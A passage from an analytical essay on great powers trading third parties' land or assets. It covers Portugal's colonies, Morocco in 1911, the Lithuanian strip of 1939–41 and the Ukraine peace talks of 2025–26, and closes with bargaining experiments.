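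In July Kühlmann asked Grey's secretary directly whether Britain and Portugal had signed anything to confirm their alliance after 1898. Foreign Office officials decided the question was improper and needed no answer. Grey was asking Germany to renegotiate the bargain while hiding a document that directly affected its value. That was bad faith, even if his later insistence on publication would have ended the deception. In November 1913 he told the French ambassador that secret agreements "were apt to cause disappointment".

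### A payee that gains when the third party fails

Germany's complaint was partly about an incentive the bargain had created. Germany's claim would take effect only if Portugal failed, so anything that strengthened Portugal became a loss to Germany. In June 1913 the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, told Grey that Britain seemed to see itself as "medical adviser to the Portuguese Colonies", while Germany expected to be their heir. Ordinary business between Britain and Portugal could therefore cause disputes between Britain and Germany. Vincent-Smith adds that the Germans thought the agreement covered even a British firm's permit to hunt whales in Angolan waters.

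Germany could have protected itself by asking for something Britain could deliver at once, as it did over Samoa. It could also have asked Britain to promise not to renew its guarantees to Portugal. That promise would have been hard to enforce, and Portugal would have had good reason to look for another protector if it had found out.

Portugal escaped because it owned a port that Britain, one of the rivals, urgently needed. Britain's support was enough to protect it from the German claim without a war. The king of Poland had also appealed to other powers in 1772, but he had nothing to offer that would have made a war on his behalf worthwhile.

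This protection lasted only as long as it was useful to Britain. Stone writes that British governments had always interpreted the alliance according to their own interests, and Grey began bargaining over the same colonies again after the Boer War, when the port mattered less. Portugal entered the First World War on Britain's side in 1916. In April 1917 a committee of the Imperial War Cabinet recommended that Britain acquire Portuguese East Africa, "Delagoa Bay in particular", but the War Cabinet did not adopt the proposal.

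## Morocco in 1911 and Lithuania in 1939–1941: rivals who paid with their own land or gold

In 1898 Britain offered Germany a claim on Portugal's colonies, although it had money and colonies of its own. In two later bargains a strong state paid its rival with its own assets, which is closer to what the theory recommends. France gave Germany part of a French colony in 1911 in return for control of Morocco, and the Soviet Union paid Germany in gold and metals in 1941 for a strip of Lithuania. These payments did not protect Morocco or Lithuania, as they should have if strong states take from weak ones only because they cannot pay each other.

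### How France bought off its rivals in Morocco

Morocco was an independent sultanate on the western border of French Algeria. France wanted to control it, but several other governments could make that difficult. On 8 April 1904, Britain promised not to obstruct France in Morocco, and France agreed to stop asking when British troops would leave Egypt, which they had occupied since 1882 although it still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Each government gave up an objection to what the other was doing in somebody else's country. Either could revive its objection if the other broke its word, so the bargain did not depend on outside enforcement. In the published text, both governments denied any intention of changing the political status of Egypt or Morocco, but secret articles covered what would happen if they did.

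France made similar bargains with Italy and Spain, and eventually with Germany.

| Date | Rival | What France gave for a free hand in Morocco | Whose land it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Italy | A free hand in what is now Libya | The Ottoman Empire's |
| April 1904 | Britain | A free hand in Egypt | The Ottoman Empire's, under British occupation |
| October 1904 | Spain | A zone in northern Morocco | Morocco's |
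| November 1911 | Germany | Part of the French Congo | A French colony |

Only Germany received land that France governed, and it had to wait longest. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, had offered Germany nothing in 1904, although German firms also traded in Morocco. As with the laundry and the two factories, the party left out of the deal had a reason to upset it. In 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and publicly supported the sultan's independence. In 1906 an international conference at Algeciras confirmed that independence on paper, but gave France and Spain a leading part in policing the ports.

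### Agadir and the price of German consent

In 1911 France sent troops to Fez, the Moroccan capital, to suppress a rebellion. Germany claimed that this broke the Algeciras agreement, and in July a German gunboat arrived at the port of Agadir. According to The Lonsdale Battalion's *The Immediate Causes of the Great War*, which reproduces an early history of the war, France and Germany both began preparing to fight.

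When talks opened on 7 July, Germany was already willing to accept a French protectorate over Morocco in return for compensation in the French Congo and safeguards for German business in Morocco, according to Omniatlas' *Northern Africa 1912*. Germany first demanded all of the French Congo from the Sangha River to the sea, but reduced its demand after a warning from Britain, which Omniatlas describes as alarmed by Germany's growing navy.

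Under the treaty of 4 November 1911, France ceded 275,000 km², which Germany added to its colony of Kamerun and called Neukamerun. In return, Germany consented to French control of Morocco and gave France a wedge of northern Kamerun less than a tenth the size of Neukamerun. France also guaranteed that other countries could go on trading in Morocco.

The French foreign minister, Justin de Selves, gave a smaller estimate of the cession, 180,000 to 250,000 km², according to a press cable in Papers Past's *Morocco*. The cable added that France had kept enough land to link its remaining territories by rail. De Selves may have had only rough measurements, but he also had a reason to make the loss sound small.

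The 1911 negotiations over Morocco fit the model by Kennard and colleagues unusually well, because the rivals' relative strength affected the payment and not the policy. Both the German proposal of July and the treaty of November gave Morocco to France. British support for France made war less attractive to Germany, which changed only how much of central Africa France had to hand over.

### Who complained, and who had no chance to

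The settlement was unpopular in both countries. A cable in *France and Germany* (Star, Christchurch, 1911) reported that the German colonial secretary, Friedrich von Lindequist, had resigned because he disapproved of it. A *New York Times* headline of 10 November, cited in MDWiki's *Morocco–Congo Treaty*, reported that the Kaiser's son had openly applauded members of the Reichstag, the German parliament, who attacked the treaty. These critics thought Germany had received too little for backing down.

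French critics objected that France had given up land under threat. The Chamber of Deputies approved the treaty in December, but a Senate committee then questioned the government about secret contacts between the prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, and the Germans. Caillaux's government fell in January 1912, and the Senate approved the treaty the following month.

Caillaux's fall gives some support to the idea that nationalism makes it politically dangerous for a ruler to pay with his own country's land. But land in the French Congo was easier to give away than a French province would have been. Its inhabitants had no votes in France, and nobody asked them before handing them from one European government to another. France's payment does not count as an outside payment because other European powers recognised its title to the land, though this made no practical difference to the people living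 there.

Sultan Abd al-Hafid of Morocco did not take part in the agreement of November 1911. UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Spheres of Influence in Morocco* lists the parties as France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and dates the French and German ratifications to 12 March 1912. On 30 March the sultan signed the Treaty of Fez, which made Morocco a French protectorate.

### Lithuania for Lublin

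Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact on 23 August 1939, nine days before Germany invaded Poland. Their foreign ministers, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Vyacheslav Molotov, also signed a secret protocol. Soviet copies of it appear in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Secret Supplementary Protocols of the Molotov-Ribbentrop Non-Aggression Pact, 1939*. In the Baltic region, the protocol made Lithuania's northern border the line between the two countries' "spheres of interest", which put Lithuania in Germany's sphere and Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet Union's. In Poland, the line followed the Pisa, Narew, Vistula and San rivers. Molotov also stressed the Soviet interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania, and Ribbentrop declared that Germany had no political interest there.

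Ribbentrop and Molotov had left open whether a Polish state should survive. On 25 September, with Poland defeated, Stalin told the German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, that an independent remnant of Poland might cause friction between their countries. He proposed that Germany give up its claim to Lithuania in exchange for the province of Lublin and part of the province of Warsaw. Schulenburg's telegram reporting the offer is among the captured German papers that the US State Department published in 1948, and ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* reproduces it. Ribbentrop flew to Moscow, and he and Molotov signed the exchange as a second secret protocol, dated 28 September.

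Each side was therefore trading one third party's land for another's. Stalin preferred not to publicize this. Ten days earlier he had rewritten a joint announcement about Poland because he thought the German draft "presented the facts all too frankly".

Germany and the Soviet Union never agreed on a rate for exchanging Polish land for Lithuanian land, and a year later they were still arguing about whether the exchange had been fair. According to *Memorandum of the Conversation*, the German record of a meeting in Berlin on 13 November 1940, Hitler told Molotov that Lublin had not been adequate compensation for Lithuania in economic terms. Molotov replied that Germany had received Polish territory for its concession and that the Soviet Union would not have insisted on the change if Germany had not wanted it. The powers that partitioned Poland in 1772 also argued over whether their shares were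 fair, but they did so before signing their treaty.

### The strip reserved for Germany

The September protocol also gave Germany a claim to a strip of southwestern Lithuania, which it would receive if the Soviet Union took "special measures" in the country. In a telegram reproduced on ibiblio, Ribbentrop explained that Germany had acquired a pocket of Polish land around Suwałki, between East Prussia and Lithuania, which made the new border awkward.

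This transfer also depended on something happening to a weaker state. In 1898 Britain and Germany had been waiting for Portugal to fail, and neither fully controlled whether it would. Here the Soviet Union, which would have to hand over the land, would also decide when the condition was met.

On 3 October Molotov told Schulenburg that he would offer Lithuania's foreign minister the formerly Polish city of Vilna, now Vilnius, and tell him at the same time that Lithuania had to give up the strip. Schulenburg objected that this would make Germany look like "robbers" of Lithuanian territory while the Soviet Union looked like a donor. Ribbentrop asked Molotov to say nothing, but Molotov had already told the Lithuanians. He reported that they were dismayed, partly because many of their leading figures came from the strip. Stalin then asked Germany not to insist on the transfer for the moment, and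 Molotov promised in writing that Soviet troops stationed in Lithuania would stay out of the area.

On 10 October 1939 Lithuania accepted Vilna along with Soviet garrisons. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent an ultimatum and occupied the whole country, including the strip.

### Seven and a half million gold dollars

The occupation was plainly a "special measure", and in July Molotov told Schulenburg that Germany's claim to the strip was incontestable. He still asked Germany to leave the strip with Lithuania, since giving it up would be extremely inconvenient for the Soviet Union. On 2 August Ribbentrop asked what the Soviet Union would offer in exchange.

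Ten days later Molotov replied that land was unacceptable as compensation but that the Soviet Union would pay. The telegrams from these months, also in ibiblio, record his offer of 3,860,000 gold dollars within two years, in gold or goods as Germany preferred. Molotov described this as half of what the United States had paid Russia for Alaska, though half of that $7.2 million price would have been $3.6 million. In September Ribbentrop called the offer "certainly not acceptable" but agreed in principle to sell.

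On 10 January 1941 Schulenburg and Molotov signed a protocol in which Germany renounced the strip for 7.5 million gold dollars, almost twice the first offer and a little more than the price of Alaska. They fixed the equivalent at 31.5 million Reichsmarks, and ibiblio gives the terms of payment:

| Part of the price | Reichsmarks | How the Soviet Union paid |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 3,937,500 | Deliveries of non-ferrous metals within three months |
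| Seven eighths | 27,562,500 | A deduction from gold that Germany owed the Soviet Union |

The two countries had been trading Soviet raw materials for German manufactured goods, and Germany was due to make gold payments to the Soviet Union by 11 February. The Soviet Union could therefore pay most of the price by collecting less of that gold. For example, if Germany had owed gold worth 100 million Reichsmarks, it would have paid about 72.4 million and kept the rest. Their trade accounts gave them a common currency, which they had lacked when they exchanged Lithuania for Lublin. They still bargained over the strip for six months, but only over its price.

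The arrangement also suited a seller who did not trust the buyer, because Germany secured most of the price by deducting it, and the Soviet Union could not withhold that part. But unlike payment in instalments, it gave the Soviet Union no leverage over Germany afterwards.

The Soviet Union needed such a hold more than it knew, because on 18 December 1940, 23 days before the signature, Hitler had ordered his armed forces to prepare in secret for an invasion of the Soviet Union and to finish the longer preparations by 15 May 1941. Germany sold its claim to the strip while preparing to conquer it along with the rest of Lithuania. In Fearon's theory private information can cause wars, but here it helped a deal go through, since a Soviet government that knew of the order would hardly have paid 7.5 million dollars for Germany to give up its claim.

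### Did payment spare any weak state?

The Soviet Union had already occupied the strip when it began negotiating a price, so the payment did not change who ruled the people living there. It kept them under the same occupier as other Lithuanians and spared them annexation by Germany for at least a few months. Lithuania received nothing. Its minister in Berlin, Kazys Škirpa, submitted a protest against the Soviet annexation on 22 July 1940. The German Foreign Office returned it two days later, saying it could accept notes only from ministers acting for their governments.

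The Soviet government treated strong and weak claimants differently. In June 1940 it was about to demand Bessarabia from Romania, along with northern Bukovina, a region the 1939 protocol had not mentioned. Schulenburg suggested that Romania might agree more readily if Moscow returned the Romanian National Bank's gold reserve, which had been sent there for safekeeping during the First World War. Molotov refused, saying that Romania had exploited Bessarabia long enough. Under Schulenburg's proposal, the Soviet Union would have used Romania's own gold to obtain a large territory peacefully. Instead it threatened war, Germany advised Romania to yield, and Romania yielded. Less than seven months later, the Soviet Union paid Germany for a small strip of Lithuania that Soviet troops already held.

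The theory of side payments would predict this difference, because a state with money has reason to pay those who can obstruct it but not an owner who can't. Germany could make trouble if the Soviet Union kept the strip without paying, while Romania could do very little about Bessarabia once Germany had declined to help.

Payments between rivals can even leave the owner worse off. In the earlier worked example, the province that R and A both wanted had no owner. Suppose instead it belongs to M, who values it at 150, and only R is close enough to occupy it. War is worth 10 to A, so A will fight if R takes the province without paying. M's outcome then depends partly on R's cost of war, which was 20 in the original example.

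| Cost of war to R | If R cannot pay A | If R can pay A 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | R and A fight, and M loses the province (R 30, A 10, M 0) | R takes the province (R 88, A 12, M 0) |
| 60 | R stays out (R 0, A 0, M 150) | R takes the province (R 88, A 12, M 0) |

If war costs R only 20, M loses the province whether or not R can pay A, and a payment at least spares M a war on its land. If war costs R 60, R leaves the province alone until it finds a way to buy A's consent. In that case, M is safe only because the rivals cannot settle, and a settlement reduces the combined total from 150 to 100.

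Between 1905 and 1911, German opposition helped to keep Morocco's sultan formally independent, and France was unwilling to fight a European war to remove him. On that view, France gave up land in the French Congo to remove an obstacle that had been protecting Morocco. But France was also gaining control in other ways. The sultan's government had borrowed heavily from European banks and pledged its customs revenue, French officers and officials had growing influence, and French troops were in Fez before Germany asked for anything. France might have reached the same position a few years later without giving up land, especially with British support. I suspect the 1911 treaty brought the protectorate forward and made it more secure, though it is hard to know what France would have done without it.

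The strongest argument for the treaty is that it ended a crisis in which France and Germany were preparing for war. A European war in 1911 would have killed far more people than the French conquest of Morocco did, and it might not have left Morocco independent. That is a good reason for France to compensate Germany, but it does not explain why the settlement had to include Morocco, since France could also have withdrawn its troops from Fez.

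### How long the settlements lasted

The settlement lasted in Morocco itself, where Germany never regained a position and the French protectorate continued until 1956. But peace between France and Germany lasted less than three years. The treaty had left both sides resentful, though it would be wrong to blame it for the war of 1914, which began over the Balkans. Allied forces then conquered Kamerun, and the Treaty of Versailles returned Neukamerun to France, which ended up with Morocco and most of the land it had given up for it. France was able to take back what it had given, as R must be in the worked example, but only with its allies and after a world war had started.

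France's concessions to its other rivals did more damage to third parties. In September 1911, while France and Germany were still negotiating, Italy invaded the Ottoman provinces in Libya, where France had promised it a free hand in 1902. France, by then Britain's ally, did not object when Britain declared Egypt a protectorate in December 1914.

The German–Soviet settlement lasted a much shorter time. In November 1940 Hitler told Molotov that the two countries could win far more by fighting "back to back" than by quarrelling over small revisions. Germany was also receiving Soviet raw materials that weakened the British blockade, and it would lose them if it attacked. This trade should have given Germany a reason to keep its word, but Hitler expected to gain more by conquest. Hours before the invasion, according to ibiblio, Molotov asked Schulenburg why Germany was dissatisfied, and Schulenburg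 could not tell him. Germany attacked on 22 June 1941, 163 days after it sold the strip, and within a week its army held nearly all of Lithuania.

Outsiders did not learn the exact terms until after the war, when copies of the secret protocols reached the West. *The Molotov Ribbentrop Pact The Documents* (2025) notes, however, that Baltic diplomats had picked up leaks much earlier. The strip is part of Lithuania today, but the 1941 payment probably had little to do with that, because the Soviet Union reconquered the whole country in 1944 and 1945 and governed it until it regained independence.

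## Ukraine, 2025–2026: territory, frozen assets and reconstruction profits

The American plan for ending the war in Ukraine leaked on 19 November 2025, and news outlets published all 28 points within days. The German and Soviet protocols on Lithuania had stayed secret for much longer.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By late 2025 it held most of the Donbas (the Luhansk and Donetsk regions) and parts of the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Under President Donald Trump, the United States has discussed Ukraine's land, its mineral revenues and Russian money frozen abroad, sometimes with Kyiv and sometimes with Moscow first. These talks partly resemble the earlier bargains over Poland or Morocco, but Ukraine is one of the two sides in the war, has a large army and takes part in the negotiations.

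### Russia's hint about Venezuela

In the spring of 2019 Russia sent hundreds of operatives to Venezuela to support President Nicolás Maduro, whom the United States wanted to resign. Fiona Hill, who then handled Russian and European affairs on the US National Security Council, told Congress that October that the Russians had been signalling a "very strange swap arrangement between Venezuela and Ukraine". Hromadske's *'Russia Wanted Ukraine in Exchange for Venezuela'* (2019) quotes her summary of the Russian message, which was that the United States wanted Russia out of its backyard but was itself in Russia's backyard in Ukraine.

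The idea reached Washington through the Russian press and commentators, but Russia never made a formal offer. Hill later said that the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, had also hinted at it many times. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Trump sent her to Moscow in April 2019 to turn it down, and she told officials there that Ukraine and Venezuela "are not related to each other".

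The suggestion had the same form as the 1904 bargain between Britain and France over Egypt and Morocco, and neither Ukraine nor Venezuela would have had a say.

In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro anyway. Russia condemned the operation, but the United States had not needed its consent. The offer Russia had hinted at in 2019 was therefore worth less than it may have looked, because a power cannot get much for its consent if the other side can act without it. Hill thought the Kremlin would still be pleased, since the raid made it harder for Ukraine's allies to call Russia's designs illegitimate.

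### The minerals agreement of April 2025

On 30 April 2025 the United States and Ukraine agreed to set up a joint investment fund. Ukraine pays in half of its revenue from royalties and licence fees on natural resource projects. UkraineInvest's *Ukraine and the United States sign Economic Partnership Agreement*, a Ukrainian government account, says the contribution applies only to new licences for critical minerals, oil and gas. It also says the fund will reinvest all its profits in Ukraine for the first ten years, after which the partners may share them.

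The United States can make its capital contribution in money or in new military aid, which counts at its assessed value. Aid from before the agreement does not count. Suppose new licences earn Ukraine $200 million and the United States then delivers $100 million of air defence missiles. Ukraine pays half of that revenue, $100 million, into the fund, and the United States gets credit for $100 million without putting in any cash. In effect, Ukraine is paying for part of its future arms with future mineral revenue.

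The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Agreement to Establish United States-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment* (2025) announced that the United States would have first choice to acquire the resources covered by the agreement or name the buyer. The signed text, printed in The Kyiv Independent's *The full text of the US, Ukraine minerals agreement* (2025), is more limited. It lets the American partner negotiate to buy output at market prices and, for a time, bars licence holders from offering anyone else materially better terms.

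Ukraine owned the resources, and the agreement affirms its sovereignty over them and its right to decide which areas to open. Ukraine also had a veto, because the agreement could not take effect until the Ukrainian parliament ratified it, which happened on 8 May. Many people thought earlier drafts were exploitative, and the final version was much more favourable to Kyiv, which suggests that Ukraine's consent mattered. The veto is weaker now that the agreement is in force, because the agreement lasts until both governments agree to end it and overrides any Ukrainian law that conflicts with it.

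Ukraine's agreement with the United States was a side payment from a weaker state to its protector, like the money the Ottomans sent Austria in 1771, except that Ukraine pays only as new licences bring in revenue. But the agreement contains no concrete security guarantee and does not oblige the United States to send weapons.

### Land in the 28-point draft

Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, drafted the November 2025 plan with input from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. He also consulted Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy. Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025) reports that Witkoff and Kushner discussed the plan with Rustem Umerov, Ukraine's national security adviser, after meeting Dmitriev. Dmitriev said that for once "we feel the Russian position is really being heard".

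Several American senators then said Rubio had told them that the Russians had submitted the text. The White House denied this, and Rubio said publicly that the plan was genuine and meant as a starting point. *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, a point-by-point analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that some of the wording was likely Russian in origin.

The draft would have had the following effects on territory:

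- The United States and others would recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian.
- The front line would become the boundary in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia.
- Ukrainian troops would leave the part of Donetsk they still held. It would become a demilitarised zone that other countries recognised as Russian territory, and Russian troops would stay out of it.
- Russia would give up the land it held in other regions.

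CSIS estimates that Ukraine would have withdrawn from about 2,500 square miles (6,500 km²) of Donetsk and recovered about 700 square miles (1,800 km²) near Kharkiv. The draft agreement that Russia and Ukraine negotiated in 2022 left the status of the occupied land open.

Ukraine would also have limited its army to 600,000 troops and given up joining NATO. In return it would have received an end to the fighting, access to the European market and a security guarantee from the United States. The United States was to receive compensation for the guarantee, but the draft did not specify how much or from whom.

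A senior White House official told Axios that the plan was "not easy but it is good for Ukraine", and that Ukraine would probably lose more land if the war went on. That prediction was right, though Russia has advanced slowly. In November 2026 OBOZ.UA's *Большие планы провалились*, a partisan Ukrainian report, put the area of Donetsk under Ukrainian control at about 4,950 km². If that figure and the CSIS estimate are comparable, Russia took about 1,500 km² in a year and would need more than three years to take the rest of Donetsk at that rate. The remaining area includes fortified cities, which are harder to capture than fields. The draft would have given Russia all of it at once, but without the right to station troops there.

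### Frozen money and half the profits

Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of Russian assets, most of them in Europe, according to The New Arab's *What's in the US peace plan for ending the war in Ukraine?* A freeze stops Russia from using the assets, but Russia still legally owns them.

Under the draft, $100 billion of this money would go into an American-led effort to rebuild Ukraine, and Europe would add another $100 billion. The United States would receive half of the profits. The rest of the frozen Russian funds, about $200 billion by subtraction, would go into a joint American and Russian investment fund. Its stated purpose was to give both countries an incentive not to return to conflict. Under a separate point, the two countries would cooperate long-term in energy, artificial intelligence and Arctic rare earths.

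If the $200 billion for reconstruction earned 5% a year, the profit would be $10 billion and the American share $5 billion. The draft did not require the United States to put in any capital, and its share would not have depended on where the new border ran. Washington would have been like a broker on commission, who earns something from any sale and has less reason than the seller to hold out for a good price. The draft therefore gave Washington a financial reason to want a quick settlement, whatever its officials believed about Ukraine's interests.

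CSIS called the provision extraordinary and doubted that either Russia or the Europeans would agree to it. Russia wants its assets back, and the United States could not spend money that was mostly in Europe. Britain, France and Germany responded with their own draft, which would keep the assets frozen until Russia had compensated Ukraine for the damage.

The European Union had been considering a loan to Ukraine based on cash that had built up from the frozen securities. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite, so that member states no longer had to renew it unanimously every six months. But its leaders could not agree on that loan, so they decided instead to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow on the markets, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets for repayment later.

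One frozen-asset deal did go ahead in 2026. TV3's *Liaupsės Rusijai ir kaltinimai Europai* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, reports that Eldridge, an American consortium, confirmed that it was buying the foreign assets of the Russian oil company Lukoil and planned to pay with Russian securities frozen in the United States. Reuters reported that Trump's envoys had agreed the sale in Moscow in September. None of the assets exchanged belonged to Ukraine, but the deal would release Russian assets that might otherwise have served as leverage or a source of compensation.

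### Later drafts

The European counterproposal would have had Ukraine promise not to retake occupied land by force, and any talks on land swaps would have started from the front line. The proposal also raised the limit on Ukraine's army to 800,000 troops. American and Ukrainian officials then worked on a shorter text, and President Volodymyr Zelensky published a 20-point version on 23 December 2025.

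Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on *Le Monde*, describes a proposal for a free economic zone in the part of the Donbas that Ukraine held. Both armies would pull back by agreed distances, and international forces would prevent their return. Zelensky said that Ukrainians would have to approve the zone in a referendum, after a real ceasefire of at least 60 days. The two sides had still not agreed on territory or on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia occupies. The November draft would have divided the plant's electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine.

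Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus and an ally of Russia, gave a different account in November 2026. He said Russia, Ukraine and the United States had all accepted a demilitarised zone on Ukrainian land, and that the plan failed because of an alleged drone attack on Putin's residence on 29 December. His account blames Ukraine, and it is hard to reconcile with the gaps in the text Zelensky had published six days before the alleged attack.

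### Business offers, then land for peace

The war with Iran interrupted the talks for eight months. When Witkoff and Kushner met Vladimir Putin on 5 September 2026, the new inducements they had to offer included American investment in Russian oil and titanium, the return of American airlines to Russian airspace and renewed pipeline gas sales to Europe. American officials repeatedly said that none of this would happen until the war was over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les États-Unis écartent les accords commerciaux avec la Russie dans les pourparlers* (2026) reports that Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov spoke of large, mutually beneficial projects.

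The Kremlin called off a three-way meeting planned for early October, accusing Ukraine of air strikes on the day of Russia's parliamentary elections. On 10 November the three delegations met in Abu Dhabi, where Russia repeated its demand for the rest of Donetsk, according to Zoria's *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

By then Russia had lost interest in the business offers, according to an official quoted in The Irish Times' *Donald Trump shelves plans for business deals with Russia* (2026), who said the Russians had made it clear that they "were not in the market for this kind of thing". Another said Washington had turned to a more traditional approach, "land for peace". An American official called these reports inaccurate and said postwar economic engagement was still part of the talks.

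By late November 2026 the two sides had agreed neither on a ceasefire nor on the territory. Their positions were as follows:

- **Russia** demands the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that it has not captured, and its officials say that it will take them by force otherwise. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (2026) reports that they call this condition non-negotiable.
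- **Ukraine** refuses to hand over the land, and its officials doubt that Russia would stop there.
- **European leaders** are ready to talk to Putin, but want a ceasefire first.
- **The United States** wants a settlement soon. Kushner told *Politico* that most European borders had changed over time through wars, treaties or compromises, and that the point was to stop the killing, not to decide who was right.

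Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* cites a *Financial Times* report that the Trump administration expected a deal by early January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Trump denied having any deadline. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said that peace by the new year would be a miracle.

### Which of these are outside payments

The rivals in this war are Russia and Ukraine, and the stake is Ukrainian land. If Ukraine gives up Donetsk to end the fighting, that may be unjust, but it is a concession by one of the rivals.

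The land would become an outside payment if the United States delivered it to Russia in return for something Russia gave the United States. The 28-point draft had the elements of such a trade, since it combined a Ukrainian withdrawal with American profits and joint investment. But nothing in the published record shows that one was given in exchange for the other. The offers of September 2026 suggest the opposite, because the United States was using business to try to persuade Russia to stop fighting, though American companies would also have profited.

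| What would change hands | Legal owner | Who proposed it, and who would gain | What was asked in return | Ukraine's veto | Outside payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free hand in Ukraine (2019) | Ukraine | Russia hinted at it, for itself | Russia would stop backing Maduro | None | Yes, but the US refused |
| Half of new licence revenue (2025) | Ukraine | The US and Ukraine, for a joint fund | Investment or new arms | Yes, until ratification | No, Ukraine was the payer |
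| The rest of Donetsk | Ukraine | The US draft, for Russia | Peace, a guarantee and some occupied land | Yes, while its army holds the land | Only if Russia paid the US for it |
| Half the nuclear plant's electricity | Ukraine | The US draft, for Russia | Restarting the plant | Weak, since Russia holds the plant | No, part of a settlement with Ukraine |
| $100 billion of frozen assets | Russia | The US draft, for Ukraine's reconstruction and US profits | Sanctions relief and recognition | None, but Europe held most of the money | No, Russia was the payer |
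| $100 billion from Europe | European states | The US draft, for the same purpose | No clear return | None, but Europe could refuse | No, though Europe had not agreed to it |

Ukraine also had a claim against Russia for war damage. The draft would probably have ended that claim, because all parties would have agreed to make no claims over the war. Ukraine would have had to sign the claim away itself, as with the land. But it cannot veto American recognition of Russian control. Recognition belongs to the state that grants it, so the United States would have been giving Russia an American asset, although Ukraine would have borne the loss.

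### How much Ukraine's veto is worth

The Ukrainian constitution requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory, and polls have consistently shown that giving up land is unpopular. A formal veto did not prevent the partition of Poland in 1772, and Ukraine's veto matters mainly because Russia would have to fight for the rest of Donetsk. A year after the 28-point draft, Ukraine had not withdrawn from the part of Donetsk it held.

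Ukraine can veto a deal, but it depends on foreign support, and the United States can make refusal harder. If Washington withheld weapons until Ukraine gave way, the veto would be purely formal. One European official told the *Financial Times* that the Americans were pressing hard and might want many Ukrainian concessions. This pressure is one reason that signatures alone cannot settle whether a payment is an outside payment. A party may sign because it prefers the deal to war, or because another power has made war much worse for it.

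Ukraine also has allies in American politics. Zelensky said he would turn to the new Congress if Trump could not persuade Putin to stop by the end of the year, and the American envoys warned Moscow that Congress might become tougher on Russia. Neither Poland in 1772 nor Morocco in 1911 could rely on such allies within the powers that decided its future.

### Why the business offers bought nothing

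US envoys offered Russia business before they turned to Ukrainian land. The United States has plenty of money, so a budget limit cannot explain the change. Russia may want the Donbas more than any plausible amount of investment, in which case the United States could not use money in place of land.

The offer was also a poor way to buy a concession on land. Russia expected any broad peace to ease sanctions and bring private companies back, so the offer added little. Russia could have the business projects whether or not it got the Donbas.

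Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace with the whole Donbas is worth 60 to Russia, peace along the front line is worth 40 and continued war is worth 45. Without a business deal, Russia fights on. If any peace brings a deal worth 10, peace along the front line is worth 50, more than war. But Russia can hold out for the whole Donbas and the deal, worth 70 together. If it thinks Ukraine will eventually give way with probability q, and that the war will otherwise continue, holding out is worth 45 + 25q. This exceeds 50 when q is more than 20%.

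If the United States offered the deal only for peace along the front line, holding out would be worth 45 + 15q to Russia, which would prefer it only if q were more than 33%. Tying the payment to the concession makes the payment work in more cases. Talk of "land for peace" has the opposite effect, because it gives Russia reason to think q is high.

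## Experiments on bargains that can be struck at an outsider's expense

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time, such as whether two bargainers can pay each other or whether they know what a third person will get. They can't do this with real cases, for example to see how the partition of Poland would have gone with a richer Russia, or the Ukraine talks without the business offers.

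### Pairs who can pay each other

Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), in *The Coase Theorem*, tested whether people who can bargain freely and pay each other choose the outcome with the highest combined value to them. Two subjects saw a list of outcomes, each worth different amounts to the two of them. The winner of a coin toss could impose any outcome alone, but the two could also agree on one and transfer money between them.

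Most pairs chose the outcome with the largest total, as Coase's argument predicts. Their division of the money fit the theory less well, because many coin-toss winners agreed to an equal split that left them with less than they could have taken alone. For example, if the winner can take 12 alone and the pair can earn 14 together, the winner should get at least 12 under the theory, but an equal split gives 7. Perhaps winning a coin toss didn't feel like a good enough reason to take more.

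People who can pay each other usually reach the largest joint payoff and are often generous to the other bargainer, but in these experiments the other bargainer could talk to them.

### A third player who cannot refuse

Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, ran an ultimatum game with a third player who had no say in the outcome. They recruited 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In each round, a proposer divided 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among the three players and had to give each at least 5 points. A responder then accepted or refused the division, and a refusal left all three with nothing.

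The researchers varied what the responder learned before deciding. In the sessions that rotated through all three conditions, responders judged 108 proposals in each.

| What the responder saw | Responder's share | Third player's share | Refusals out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | About 40 | About 10 | 1 |
| Only the responder's own share | About 40 | Close to the minimum of 5 | 3 |
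| Only the third player's share | Very little | More than the responder's | 18 |

When responders saw the whole proposal, proposers in the later rounds kept about 70 points for themselves. They gave the third player about half as much when the responder could not see that share. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers had no intrinsic interest in a fair result. Proposers gave the third player something because they believed responders would protect that player, but they gave little because they soon learned, or already expected, that this protection was weak.

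Responders with some experience never refused an offer purely for the third player's sake. Most refusals (23 of 39 across all sessions) came from responders who could see only the third player's share, and they refused when that share was high as well as when it was low. Güth and van Damme think these responders were guessing at their own share, taking a tiny amount for the third player as a sign of a greedy proposer and a large amount as a sign of one who was only pretending to be generous.

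Refusing a deal did little to help the third player in this game, because it wiped out that player's share too. But in the worked example, T keeps land worth 40 if R and A fail to agree, so A could protect T by refusing. The experiment may therefore understate how often people would refuse a deal for someone else's sake.

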